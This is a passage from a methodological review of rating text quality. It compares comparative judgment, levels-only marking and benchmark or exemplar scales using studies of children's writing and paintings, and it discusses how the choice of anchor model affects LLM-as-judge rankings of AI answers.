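| One mark, standardised by examiner | 1 | 7 | 0.512 | 0.576 |
| Two marks, averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.556 | 0.620 |
| Two marks, standardised and averaged | 2 | 14 | 0.577 | 0.646 |
| Seventeen marks, averaged | 17 | 119 | 0.660 | 0.740 |

Real and artificial comparisons both predicted the other results better than a single mark did, so seeing two essays together had no clear benefit of its own. Standardising each examiner's marks recovered between a third and a half of real comparisons' advantage over a single mark. Two standardised marks predicted the other results at least as well as 13.4 comparisons and took about 60% as long.

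The marking times are rough. Software timed the comparisons at 3.5 minutes each, but Benton and Gallacher estimated seven minutes per mark from a questionnaire about a longer task. Walland and Benton later found an average of 8.92 minutes in records from real exam marking of similar essays. At that speed, marking an essay twice would take about 18 minutes, still less than the 23.5 minutes for comparisons.

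One clear advantage of comparing is speed. A comparison covers two essays in half the time it takes to mark one in detail, so it is about four times as fast per essay, which makes it practical to collect opinions from many raters. Benton and Gallacher therefore wondered whether a simpler way of marking could be just as fast.

Walland and Benton tried this with a method they call levels-only marking. In detailed marking, an examiner chooses a level for each of two criteria and then an exact mark within that level. In levels-only marking, raters chose only the level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. This is an absolute rating on a short scale with a written description of each level. Each of 150 essays got five such ratings, and Walland and Benton worked out what fewer ratings would have achieved. They compared all the methods by how well the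 scores predicted the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgments per essay | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed marking | 1 | 149 | 0.50–0.73 in earlier studies | 0.60–0.64 |
| Levels-only marking | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Levels-only marking | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Levels-only marking | 5 | 261 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
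| Comparative judgment | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparative judgment | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparative judgment | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three quick ratings predicted the other essay's score as well as ten comparisons did, in about half the time. They took barely longer than one detailed mark. Comparative judgment did particularly badly when time was short, because four comparisons give little information about where an essay ranks among 150 others.

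Walland and Benton used a different set of 150 essays for each method, so that raters wouldn't speed up by recognising essays they had already seen. This made the times more realistic but weakened the comparison of quality, and the differences in correlation between levels-only marking and comparative judgment were not statistically significant. The reliability figures also come from different formulas. The hours leave out training and monitoring, and including these could favour comparative judgment because it needs no detailed mark scheme.

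The raters also ranked packs of ten essays from best to worst, and the results are another reason not to rely on SSR. With each essay in an average of 7.5 packs, reliability was 0.92, the highest figure for any method, but the correlation with the other essay was only 0.64, lower than for three quick ratings. This may be partly because this set of essays was harder to predict from, since even the original marks had a correlation of only 0.60. Ranking may also have inflated the reliability. A pack of ten contains 45 pairs, but a rater who misjudges one essay gets several pairs wrong at once, so a pack provides less evidence than 45 independent judgments would.

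## How is a scale of exemplars built, and which exemplars work best?

Comparative judgment scores only the items compared in one session. A new batch needs a new round of comparisons, and its scores have their own zero point. To build a scale of exemplars, raters compare a set of items once, and researchers keep a few of those items as fixed points. Later raters place new items on the scale by comparing them with these exemplars.

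Scales of exemplars go back to at least 1965, when a pamphlet from the London Association for the Teaching of English arranged 28 compositions by 15-year-olds from worst to best, with a commentary on each. The education researchers Sandy Heldsinger and Stephen Humphry added a way to measure how far apart the exemplars are.

### The two-stage method

*A Two-Stage Method for Obtaining Reliable Teacher Assessments of Writing* (Humphry and Heldsinger, 2020) tests a version in which the first stage is an ordinary comparative judgment session. Children aged 5 to 12 in Western Australia wrote 160 stories, each using one of six openings or another that their teacher supplied. Twenty-three teachers had half an hour of training and then compared random pairs, choosing the story that showed more advanced writing. They made 3,532 comparisons, so each story appeared in about 44. The separation index,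 which is closely related to SSR, was 0.963.

Humphry and Heldsinger rescaled the scores to a mean of 330 and a standard deviation of 80 so that teachers wouldn't have to deal with negative numbers. They then chose 17 stories about 20 points apart, from 160 to 500, each typical of its level. On the original scale, 20 points is about 0.85 log-odds, which means teachers would prefer the higher of two neighbouring exemplars about 70% of the time. With much closer spacing, teachers would often disagree about the order of the exemplars. Humphry and Heldsinger also studied all 160 stories in order and wrote descriptions of what changes from one level to the next.

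In the second stage, 49 new participants, nearly all classroom teachers, scored 25 of the remaining stories. Each story appeared on screen beside the scale and its exemplars. The participant decided whether the story was level with an exemplar, slightly above it, slightly below the next one, or halfway between the two.

| | 12 invited teachers | 37 volunteers seeking certification |
|---|---|---|
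| Average correlation between two raters | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Lowest and highest correlation | 0.614 and 0.972 | 0.602 and 0.997 |
| Average correlation with the mean of the other raters | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Standard deviation of severity | 16 points | 14 points |

Even with the exemplars, some teachers scored more harshly than others. The harshest teacher scored the stories 31.5 points lower than the others did on average, more than one and a half steps on the scale. Correlations don't measure such differences in severity. Counting them as error lowers the reliability of one invited teacher's score modestly, from about 0.84 to 0.79, if the stories' average scores, which have a standard deviation of 64 points, reflect real differences in quality. Severity matters more when one harsh teacher scores a whole class, or one harsh rater scores all of a model's outputs.

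The correlations are high partly because stories by five-year-olds and twelve-year-olds are easy to tell apart. The 25 stories also came from the set that Humphry and Heldsinger had used to build the scale, so the experiment doesn't show how well the exemplars work for a different kind of text.

The method has also been used with younger children and with speech. In an earlier study of short recounts by younger children, the average correlation between each teacher's scores and the other teachers' ranged from 0.897 to 0.984. In *A two stage assessment method for assessing oral language in early childhood*, Humphry applied the method to spoken stories by children aged about four to nine and found it valid and reliable, which is encouraging for anyone who wants exemplars for synthetic speech.

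### Can experts choose the exemplars without comparisons?

A quicker way to build a scale is to ask a few experts to rate some texts and keep those on which they agree. Bouwer and colleagues took their five benchmarks from a scale built this way. Each benchmark had to represent its level well and have similar ratings from the two experts who rated the texts. Bouwer and colleagues also included the benchmarks in a comparative judgment session and put the results on a similar scale, which makes it possible to check the spacing between benchmarks.

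| Benchmark | Score on the experts' scale | Score from comparative judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Highest quality | 130 | 121 |
| High quality | 115 | 111 |
| Average quality | 100 | 98 |
| Low quality | 85 | 94 |
| Lowest quality | 70 | 74 |

The comparisons put the benchmarks in the same order but space them differently. The "low" and "average" benchmarks are only 4 points apart in the comparisons, while the lowest two are 20 apart. When a rater gives a text 92 because it falls between "low" and "average", the actual difference between the texts may be much smaller than the difference in scores. Chance could explain some of the uneven spacing, since a typical score from this session has a standard error of about 6 points. Experts can probably put exemplars in the right order, but anyone who wants to treat the distances between them as measurements also needs comparisons.

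Poorly chosen benchmarks can make ratings worse. Bouwer and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which this happened with benchmarks that failed to separate weak, average and strong writing. They also warn that their own scale works only for one kind of text and one task, which was to explain what a school is.

Choosing exemplars that raters agree on also has a drawback. Raters tend to disagree about texts with mixed qualities, such as an accurate explanation of why the sky is blue that a ten-year-old couldn't follow. If the developer leaves out all such texts, raters have no exemplar to help them with the outputs they find hardest to place.

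### Extending a scale with linking items

A scale eventually needs to be extended. A developer's models may start to write answers better than the top exemplar, or users may ask about new topics. Instead of starting again, the developer can include some items from the old scale in a new comparison session. These linking items get a second score, and the developer adds the average difference between their old and new scores (old minus new) to every new score.

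If each score has a standard error of 0.4 log-odds, the difference between one item's two scores has a standard error of 0.57, and the average difference across ten linking items has a standard error of 0.18. Linking items from near the top of the scale are better for extending it upwards, because an item that loses every comparison in the new session gives little information about where that session's scale begins.

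The linking items also show whether the two scales are compatible. If nine of them shift by about 1.0 and the tenth by 3.0, raters judged the tenth differently when it appeared alongside the new items, and the developer should probably drop it. If the gaps between linking items are all wider in one session, the two scales have different units, and the developer has to rescale one before adding a shift to align them.

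Exam boards also use comparisons to put marks from different exams on a common scale. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* describes a method for this called simplified pairs, in which judges compare scripts from two exams. It doesn't require a Bradley–Terry model or several comparisons per script. The article examines what happens if some scripts carry the wrong marks, which is a risk for any method that uses existing scores to link scales.

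### How precisely do anchors locate a new output?

Suppose raters compare a new output with an anchor n times, and the output's chance of winning each time is p. The expected number of wins is np, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). In the Bradley–Terry model, raising the output's score by a small amount h raises p by about p(1 − p)h, and so raises the expected number of wins by np(1 − p)h. Dividing the random variation in wins by the number of wins that one unit of score is worth gives the standard error of the score:

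standard error = √(np(1 − p)) / (np(1 − p)) = 1 / √(np(1 − p))

Each comparison contributes p(1 − p) units of information, where p is the probability that the output beats the anchor. If the two are equally good, p is 0.5, and ten comparisons give 2.5 units of information and a standard error of 0.63 log-odds. If the output beats the anchor 90% of the time, ten comparisons give only 0.9 units and a standard error of 1.05. It would take 28 comparisons with this weaker anchor to match ten with the equal one, and about 250 if the output won 99% of the time.

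Even 0.63 is a wide margin. If an output wins five of ten comparisons, the 95% interval for how often raters would prefer it to the anchor runs from 22% to 78%.

The formula treats the anchor's score as exact. If that score has a standard error of 0.3, the total error after ten comparisons with an equal anchor rises from 0.63 to 0.70, and more comparisons with the same anchor can't remove the added error. Spreading the comparisons over several anchors of similar quality averages out most of it. The formula also assumes that choices are independent, but ten choices by the same rater are not, because that rater's taste affects all of them.

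Placing an output on a full scale gives more information than a single comparison, because the rater chooses among many positions. In Humphry and Heldsinger's experiment, one invited teacher's errors, including severity, had a standard deviation of roughly 33 points, or 1.4 log-odds. By the formula above, one placement located a story about as well as two comparisons with an anchor of equal quality. A placement took about 7.4 minutes.

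### Why anchors at several levels are needed

An anchor is most informative when it is as good as the new output, but nobody knows beforehand how good the output is. With ten comparisons, raters could compare the output ten times with an anchor at 0, or twice with each of five anchors at −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3.

| True score of the output | Standard error, one anchor at 0 | Standard error, five anchors |
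|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 1.5 or −1.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 3 or −3 | 1.49 | 1.05 |

The single anchor is more precise for average outputs and for fairly good or bad ones, but much less precise at the extremes. An output with a true score of 3 has a 62% chance of winning all ten comparisons with the anchor at 0. If it did, it would have no finite score, and raters could not tell it from an even better output.

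Raters can get most of the benefit of both designs by starting with the middle anchor, then moving to a higher one if the output wins or a lower one if it loses. If the first three comparisons find the nearest of the five anchors, the other seven keep the standard error at or below about 0.8 for any output between −3.75 and 3.75. A few early comparisons will send raters in the wrong direction, so the actual standard error is somewhat higher.

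This is adaptive pairing, but fixed anchors should greatly reduce the inflation it can cause. If an output reaches a high anchor by luck, it will start to lose comparisons, because the anchor's score doesn't depend on the session. The developer still has to use random pairs when building the scale, or the anchors' scores may be too far apart.

### Anchors for 150 paintings

In a study by Zhao and colleagues, experts rated Chinese paintings with exemplars at hand. Before they began, they looked through reference paintings that illustrated the levels from 1 to 5 on each aesthetic dimension, and they could reopen them in a side panel at any time. Their ratings were therefore close to benchmark ratings, but the experts still agreed more closely when comparing paintings (a Kendall's W of 0.795) than when rating them (0.697).

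The advantage appeared in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and aesthetic dimension. It also held when Zhao and colleagues converted the ratings into wins, ties and losses on the same 612 pairs per category. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.373 for the preferences and 0.309 for the converted ratings, and all five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs in the preferences and 28.7% in the converted ratings. But the experts spent about 108 hours comparing and 7 hours rating. They also rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day rest, so they already knew the paintings when comparing.

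Zhao and colleagues also used some of the rated paintings as anchors, to place the preferences on a scale from 1 to 5. For each combination of category and dimension, they looked for two paintings at each of levels 2, 3 and 4, choosing those whose expert ratings varied least. They left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid distortions at the ends of the scale. Some combinations had only three suitable anchors.

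They then calculated the scores with a version of Elo, the rating system used in chess:

1. Every painting starts with 1,500 points.
2. After each comparison, the winner takes points from the loser. It takes 16 if the two were level, up to 32 if the loser had been far ahead, and almost none if the loser had been far behind. In comparisons that involve an anchor, the maximum is 6, so that anchors move slowly.
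3. After each pass through all the comparisons, every anchor moves 15% of the way back to a target set by its ratings, with 400 points between levels. An anchor with a target of 1,900 that has slipped to 1,800 goes back up to 1,815.
4. After 150 passes with gradually smaller steps, an S-shaped curve converts points to scores between 1 and 5. One curve, fitted to the anchors from all 15 combinations, serves for every painting.

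Comparisons can still move an anchor, but a steady pull resists the change. The other paintings have no such pull, so their positions depend on which paintings they beat.

As a check, Zhao and colleagues recalculated the scores with a Bradley–Terry model that allows ties and pulls the same anchors towards their ratings. They also ran both methods without pulling the anchors.

| Agreement between the two methods | With anchors | Without anchors |
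|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| Average difference between scores, on the 1–5 scale | 0.157 | 0.282 |
| Combinations with similar distributions of scores | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |

Without anchors, the two methods ranked the paintings almost identically but gave them different scores. The anchors therefore fixed what a 3 or a 4 meant and added nothing to the order, which came from the comparisons. With anchors, the two methods' scores agreed better, partly because both methods pull the same paintings towards the same ratings. This agreement shows that the scores don't depend much on the choice of method, but they could still be wrong.

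The common scale is also weak because different experts judged each category, and nobody compared a landscape with a flower painting. If the landscape experts were harsher, a landscape rated 4 is better than a flower painting rated 4. Zhao and colleagues accept that their anchors define a scale these experts agreed on, not a universal one.

All 150 paintings were made by people, not AI. An expert can take in two paintings at a glance, but not two long chatbot answers.

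### Which models make poor anchors?

Developers often rank language models by having another model judge their answers. To reduce the number of comparisons, the judge compares each model's answers only with those of a single anchor model, often one of the strongest. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. For each of 750 difficult prompts, five judge models compared every pair of answers from 22 models, about 866,000 comparisons in all. The researchers then used each model in turn as the only anchor and checked how closely the resulting ranking matched the one from all pairs. They measured the match with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical.

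The strongest and weakest models were generally the worst anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, tau was 0.957 when the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B was the anchor, 0.827 with the low-ranking Llama 4 Maverick and 0.818 with the top-ranking o3. Across the five judges, the gap between the best and worst anchors was 0.13 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.18 and 0.31 when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared the rankings with human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between models' answers. Switching from the worst judge to the best improved the match with human votes by 0.18, so choosing an anchor deserves at least as much care as choosing a judge.

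The reason is the same as for a single output. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts can't show which of the other models is better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative for two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the best anchor. To detect that one model beats another on 55% of informative prompts, a developer needs 617 informative prompts. That requires a benchmark of 1,372 prompts with o3 or 1,012 with o3 Mini, and this one has only 750.

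An average model does not always make a good anchor. The share of informative prompts explained about 59% of the variation in how well the anchors worked. With Qwen3 235B as the anchor, a respectable 57.6% of prompts were informative, but the resulting ranking was among the furthest from the all-pairs ranking, at 0.844, and among the closest to the human ranking.

Using several anchors helps, though less than avoiding a bad one. A single random anchor had an average tau of 0.92, and adding more random anchors raised this towards 1. Using only the strongest model as an anchor gave 0.82, so choosing it by default is worse, on average, than choosing at random.

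Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise against a single outside anchor in three situations. With up to three models, comparing all pairs takes no more judgments than comparing each one with an anchor. If the developer wants to compare one model with the others, such as a newly trained model with similar existing ones, that model should be the anchor, and the developer should avoid conclusions about the other pairs. If only certain pairs matter, the judge should compare those directly. For a full ranking of four or more models, they recommend a mid-ranking anchor, first checked on a small sample. Ten prompts were enough to identify the worst anchors.

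With human raters, too, a comparison gives little information when the winner is predictable, because the information depends on the odds and not on who is judging. It is also still true that an anchor is mediocre only relative to a particular group of answers. As models improve, an answer that was once average will lose to every new one.

The size of the losses probably doesn't carry over to human raters, because they are likely to disagree more than repeated runs of one judge model, which makes lopsided results rarer. If a judge model prefers an output to a weak anchor 95% of the time and people prefer it 80% of the time, the human comparison gives more than three times as much information. But the same human noise also shrinks the gaps between the outputs, so it isn't an advantage. The anchors also differ, because an anchor model writes a new answer to each prompt, some good and some bad,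 while a human rater's anchor is usually one fixed text. People can also get used to an anchor they see often, and a reference on the screen may bias what they prefer.

### A plan for 1,000 AI answers

Suppose a developer wants scores for 1,000 AI-written explanations of science for ten-year-olds. The explanations answer different questions, just as the children's stories in Western Australia started from different openings. Assume quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9 log-odds, the value Bramley considered realistic for essays. Comparing two randomly chosen explanations then gives about half the maximum information.

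An anchored design could follow the procedure that Zhao and colleagues used to label 3,000 paintings with a judge model. They compared all pairs in a random pool of 50, fixed those scores, and compared each remaining painting with ten from the pool. For the 1,000 explanations, the steps would be:

1. Draw 50 answers at random and have at least ten raters share the 1,225 possible pairs. Each answer appears in 49 comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 0.40.
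2. Choose ten anchors, two near each of −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3. Leave out answers on which raters' choices often contradict the fitted scores. About five of the 50 should lie beyond 2.5 at each end, so there will be some choice even there.
3. Compare each of the other 950 answers with anchors ten times, using several raters. Start in the middle, move up or down, and spend most of the comparisons at the level where the results are mixed.
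4. Have raters compare about 300 random pairs of new answers directly, and check that the higher-scoring answer wins as often as the scores predict.

The table leaves out the 300 checks and the errors in the anchors' own scores. The last row uses the error in the invited teachers' placements.

| Design | Judgments | Comparisons per new answer | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, once each | 499,500 | 999 | 0.09 |
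| Random pairs | 10,000 | 20 | 0.63 |
| Anchored, anchors drawn at random from the 50 | 1,225 + 9,500 = 10,725 | 10 | 0.89 |
| Anchored, mostly nearby anchors | 1,225 + 9,500 = 10,725 | 10 | 0.7–0.8 |
| Three raters place each answer on the anchored scale | 1,225 + 2,850 = 4,075 | none | 0.8 |

Comparing all pairs is infeasible because it would take more than 8,000 hours at one minute each. Surprisingly, random pairs work better than anchored comparisons for about the same number of judgments, because a comparison between two new answers provides information about both, while half the information in an anchored comparison is about an anchor whose score is already fixed.

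Anchored comparisons can still take less time. With random pairs, raters read 20,000 answers, counting repeats. In the anchored design, they read about 12,000, plus ten anchors that they soon know well. With anchors, the developer can also score a new answer as soon as it arrives. With random pairs, a second batch of 1,000 needs linking items to put it on the first batch's scale, although 50 of them would add only about 500 judgments.

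Placing answers directly on the scale needs the fewest judgments. Even if a placement took twice as long as a comparison, three placements would take less time than ten comparisons. Bouwer and colleagues needed 366 benchmark ratings for 183 texts, compared with 1,353 random comparisons for the same texts. However, the estimate of 0.8 is the least certain in the table because it comes from teachers scoring children's stories. Raters may be less consistent with AI answers that are all fluent and differ mainly in accuracy or tone.

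The plan would not work for two answers to each of 500 unrelated prompts. Raters can't sensibly compare a poem with code, so every prompt would need its own anchor, and someone would have to establish that all 500 anchors were equally good. A developer who only wants to know which answer to each prompt is better can skip the scale and collect 500 direct preferences, or 1,500 if three raters judge each pair.

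## Do exemplars make raters of writing more consistent?

A scale of exemplars takes many hours to build, so it is worth building only if it makes raters noticeably more consistent. The most direct evidence comes from school writing, where researchers have long known that raters disagree. *Benchmark rating procedure, best of both worlds?* (Bouwer, Koster and van den Bergh, 2023) describes a 1961 study in which 53 people from different professions graded 300 texts without any criteria. Every text got at least five different grades. The average correlation between raters was 0.41 among English teachers and 0.22 among business executives. Some raters cared most about ideas, and others about form, style, mechanics or wording.

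### Benchmarks, a checklist or a general impression

Bouwer and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether exemplars help. The first used letters from 34 primary-school pupils, who had each written to two fictional companies about a problem with a promotion. One promotion involved collecting points from candy bars and the other collecting Smurfs at a supermarket. Thirty-six undergraduates rated the letters without any training, using one of three methods assigned at random:

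- Eleven gave each letter a score from 1 to 10 for their general impression, with five criteria in mind, such as content and structure.
- Thirteen filled in a checklist of 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the letter had a formal salutation. The score was the number of yeses.
- Twelve used benchmark rating, with five annotated benchmark letters spaced 15 points apart from 70 to 130.

Each student rated the letters from only one of the two tasks. Bouwer and colleagues measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which estimates the reliability of several raters' average score. They used the Spearman–Brown formula to estimate the reliability of a single rater's scores.

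| Reliability of one rater | General impression | Checklist | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candy-bar letters | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Smurf letters | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Raters were more consistent with benchmarks than with general impressions on the candy-bar letters and less consistent on the Smurf letters, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.15 and 0.23). The experiment could have missed a modest effect, since each figure comes from 34 letters and four to seven raters. With every method, reliability was below 0.70 for a single rater and above 0.70 for three raters together.

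### What the benchmarks changed

Bouwer and colleagues also divided the variance in the scores into components, and here the benchmarks made a large difference.

| Source of variance | General impression | Checklist | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils' general writing ability | 23% | 28% | 33% |
| Difference in scores between the two tasks | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Pupils doing better on one task than the other | 10% | 27% | 18% |
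| Raters' severity | 35% | 8% | 8% |
| Raters' views of particular letters, and random error | 26% | 37% | 35% |

Differences in raters' severity accounted for 35% of the variance in scores when raters gave general impressions, but 8% when they used benchmarks. The standard deviation of severity was about the same as that of letter quality with general impressions, and about 0.4 times as large with benchmarks.

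Cronbach's alpha does not show this improvement because it ignores constant differences between raters. The variance components allow us to calculate one rater's reliability on a single task with and without severity. Differences in quality between letters make up 23 + 10 = 33% of the variance for general impressions and 33 + 18 = 51% for benchmarks. If severity doesn't count as error, the reliabilities are almost equal:

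General impression: 33 / (33 + 26) = 0.56

Benchmarks: 51 / (51 + 35) = 0.59

If severity does count as error, benchmarks are much more reliable:

General impression: 33 / (33 + 35 + 26) = 0.35

Benchmarks: 51 / (51 + 8 + 35) = 0.54

The benchmarks therefore mainly helped raters agree on what score a letter of a given quality should get, and did little to help them agree on which letters were better. The exact percentages are uncertain because only 11 raters gave general impressions and only 12 used benchmarks. Humphry and Heldsinger's teachers, who had 17 exemplars, also differed little in severity. The standard deviation of their severity was about a quarter of the standard deviation of the stories' quality, although the stories came from a wider range of ages than the letters.

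The checklist reduced differences in severity between raters as much as the benchmarks did, so exemplars are not the only way to bring raters' scores to the same level. But checklist questions often apply to only one task, such as whether the pupil had mentioned the eight points already collected. This may be why pupils' checklist scores varied so much between the two tasks. On the Smurf letters, checklist scores correlated with benchmark scores at only 0.62, while general impressions correlated with them at 0.83. General impressions and benchmarks therefore seem to measure much the same thing, and the checklist something slightly different.

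Raters can also use criteria and exemplars together. Feenstra (2014), in *Assessing writing ability in primary education*, found that adding anchor essays to a procedure with separate criteria improved agreement between raters. The anchor essays also made the scores more valid and easier to generalise to other tasks and raters.

### Would standardising the scores work as well?

Standardising each rater's scores removes differences in severity without exemplars. It would have worked well in this experiment because everyone in a group scored the same letters, so any difference between their averages came from severity. The reliability of general impressions would then have been about 0.56, close to the 0.59 for benchmarks.

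Bouwer and colleagues conclude that benchmarks reduce the number of raters needed to measure a pupil's general writing ability. If each pupil writes four letters, two raters per letter are enough for a reliability of 0.70 with benchmarks, while the other two methods need at least three. But the advantage over general impressions also comes from differences in raters' severity. Without the variance due to severity and the difference between tasks, the reliability of one rater's score for one letter as a measure of general writing ability is 0.39 with general impressions and 0.38 with benchmarks.

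Standardising is less effective when raters score different texts, because it also removes real differences between their batches. If texts are assigned at random, standardising adds an error with a variance of about 59/n for general impressions, where n is the number of texts per rater and 59 is the percentage of variance due to quality, raters' views of particular letters and random error. With 12 texts per rater, the variance of this error is about 0.15 times that of the letters' quality, compared with 0.16 times for the severity that remained with benchmarks. Standardising therefore needs about a dozen randomly assigned texts per rater to match the benchmarks.

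Researchers can check for such problems by giving raters some texts in common. *Guidelines for the Validation of Writing Assessment in Intervention Studies* (Bouwer, Van Steendam and Lesterhuis, 2024) describes a design for projects with too many texts for everyone to read. Researchers randomly divide the texts into as many batches as there are raters, then give each rater three batches that partly overlap with other raters' batches. The overlap lets researchers estimate each rater's reliability.

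The same guidelines suggest using standardised scores to decide whether a text is good enough. This seems doubtful, because standardising gives every rater the same average. If all the answers in a dataset are poor, half of them may still have positive standardised scores, whereas a rater with benchmarks can place them all below 85.

### Can raters use the same benchmarks for other texts?

Some researchers, including Feenstra, suspected that benchmarks only help raters judge similar texts, which would mean building a new scale for every task. In their second experiment, Bouwer and colleagues had ten inexperienced undergraduates rate 120 letters, of which 40 were about candy bars, 40 were about Smurfs, and 40 advised another pupil on getting good grades for writing. After 15 minutes of training, five students used benchmarks from the candy-bar task and the other five used benchmarks from the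 Smurf task.

| Reliability of five raters' average | Candy-bar benchmarks | Smurf benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Letters on the same topic and in the same genre | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Letters on a new topic in the same genre | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Letters on a new topic in a new genre | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Reliability did not change significantly with a new topic. With a new genre, it fell significantly for the Smurf benchmarks, from 0.92 to 0.84, but the fall for the candy-bar benchmarks was not significant (p = 0.10).

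Averaging five raters hides much of the drop from 0.92 to 0.84. By the Spearman–Brown formula, one rater's reliability fell from 0.70 to 0.51, and it would take 11 raters instead of five to reach 0.92 again. The students also found the new genre much harder to rate. On a five-point scale where higher numbers meant easier, their average answer was 1.3 for letters in the new genre, 3.5 for letters on a new topic and 3.9 for letters like the benchmarks.

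The order of the tasks makes these results harder to interpret. Every student started with the letters most like the benchmarks and finished with the letters of advice. By then they had rated 80 letters, so fatigue may have lowered reliability, or practice may have hidden a larger fall. Letters of advice may also be harder to rate with any method. No group rated them without benchmarks or with benchmarks of the same genre, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from using benchmarks from a different genre.

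Cronbach's alpha also ignores severity, which the benchmarks improved most in the first experiment. Two groups rated the same letters with different benchmarks, so their average scores can partly show whether raters still agreed about levels. The averages differed by 1.0 point for the candy-bar letters, 3.6 for the Smurf letters and 2.4 for the letters of advice, which is small compared with the 15 points between neighbouring benchmarks. However, individual raters may have differed much more, since a harsh rater and a lenient one can cancel out in an average.

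Secondary-school teachers in a later project said they could use one benchmark scale for different types of text. They also felt more certain of their judgments and thought rating took less time than with general impressions or rubrics. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a measured change in reliability.

When texts differ too much for one set of benchmarks, researchers can include benchmarks for each kind of text. In *Quantifying the quality difference between L1 and L2 essays*, Tillema, van den Bergh and colleagues (2012) used benchmarks in both languages, and raters who were bilingual or nearly so, to put essays in a writer's first and second languages on a single scale. A developer could use the same benchmarks for several science questions, but would probably need others for poems or code.

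### Benchmark rating against comparative judgment

In their 2024 experiment, Bouwer and colleagues compared benchmark rating with comparative judgment on 183 texts in which children explained to an alien what a school is. Fourteen undergraduates with no experience of either method took part. Two used the benchmarks after half an hour of training. The other 12 compared random pairs of texts, six after similar training and six with only written instructions. Each student worked for about four hours, so each comparison group spent three times as long in total as the two students who used benchmarks.

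| | Benchmark rating | Comparisons, trained | Comparisons, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total rating time | about 8 hours | about 24 hours | about 24 hours |
| Reliability | ICC of 0.91 | SSR of 0.82 | SSR of 0.79 |
| Correlation with benchmark ratings | – | 0.87 | 0.81 |

A single benchmark rater had an ICC of 0.84 and needed only four hours. The correlations between the methods are about as high as their reliabilities allow. Dividing the trained group's correlation of 0.87 by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities (0.91 × 0.82) gives 1.01, and the same calculation for the untrained group gives 0.96. Both methods therefore put the texts in much the same order, apart from random error. The trained group's correlation may be higher partly because its raters picked up the same standards when they practised on the benchmark texts.

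The reliability figures do not show that benchmark rating is more reliable. Bouwer and colleagues standardised the benchmark raters' scores before calculating the ICC, which removed any differences in severity, and an ICC is not directly comparable with an SSR. The more useful finding is that benchmark rating produced reliable scores in much less time.

Other pairs of benchmark raters might not agree as closely. With 183 texts, the 95% confidence interval for the single-rater ICC is about 0.79 to 0.88, but this accounts only for the choice of texts. The two raters may have had unusually similar standards. In the 2023 experiment, one untrained benchmark rater had a reliability of only 0.48 or 0.64. The training, the type of text and the correction of spelling mistakes before rating could also have contributed to the higher figure in 2024.

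High reliability in a single group also doesn't show that exemplars caused it. Bouwer and colleagues cite five earlier writing projects that used benchmarks, with reliabilities from 0.72 to 0.90. But Nijland (2024), in *Assessing Rater Reliability and Assessment Accessibility*, found a reliability of 0.81 for six raters with neither training nor exemplars, and 0.68 for two such raters. The texts and formulas differ between these studies, so only a comparison on the same texts can show how much exemplars add.

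The eight hours also leave out the time spent building the scale, which already existed. Two benchmark ratings took about 2.6 minutes per text, while the comparisons took about 7.9. If a developer spent 24 rater hours building a new scale, saving 5.3 minutes per text would make up for that time after about 275 texts. If raters could use the scale for only one small batch, comparisons would take less time overall.

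Bouwer and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with experienced raters and with other texts, especially longer ones, which may be harder to rate. A replication would also need more than two benchmark raters.

### Scores near the middle of the scale

Benchmark ratings were more concentrated near the middle of the scale than comparative judgment scores, although a few very low ratings extended their range further down. The comparison session also included the benchmark texts, so it is possible to see how many texts each method placed above and below them.

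| Share of texts | Benchmark rating | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Below the "low" benchmark | 14% | 33% |
| Between the "low" and "high" benchmarks | 76% | 43% |
| At or above the "high" benchmark | 10% | 24% |

Comparisons put the "low" and "high" benchmarks only 17 points apart instead of 30, so we would expect fewer than half of the texts to fall between them. Raters who had both benchmarks still placed three-quarters of the texts there. They may have paid more attention to the numbers than to the texts, for example by treating 85 as a very low score and avoiding it unless a text was clearly bad. Chance error in the benchmarks' own comparison scores could also explain the result.

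The bunching has little effect on the order of the texts, so the two methods could still correlate at 0.87. It matters more when a developer sets a cut-off. Discarding every text below the "low" benchmark would remove 14% according to the benchmark ratings and 33% according to the comparisons.

Standardising each rater's scores wouldn't solve this problem. It can give two raters' scores the same spread, but it can't restore differences that a rater didn't record. If a rater gives 95 to two texts of different quality, the two scores will still be equal after standardising.

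### How the choice of anchors changes the scores

Even when raters use the same criteria, their scores depend on which exemplars they see. Osborn Popp, Ryan and Thompson studied this in *The critical role of anchor paper selection in writing assessment* (2009), which Bouwer and colleagues cite as a warning about badly chosen benchmarks. Raters scored the same school texts with the same rubric but different anchor papers. The anchors came from a single grade in one condition and from three grades in the other.

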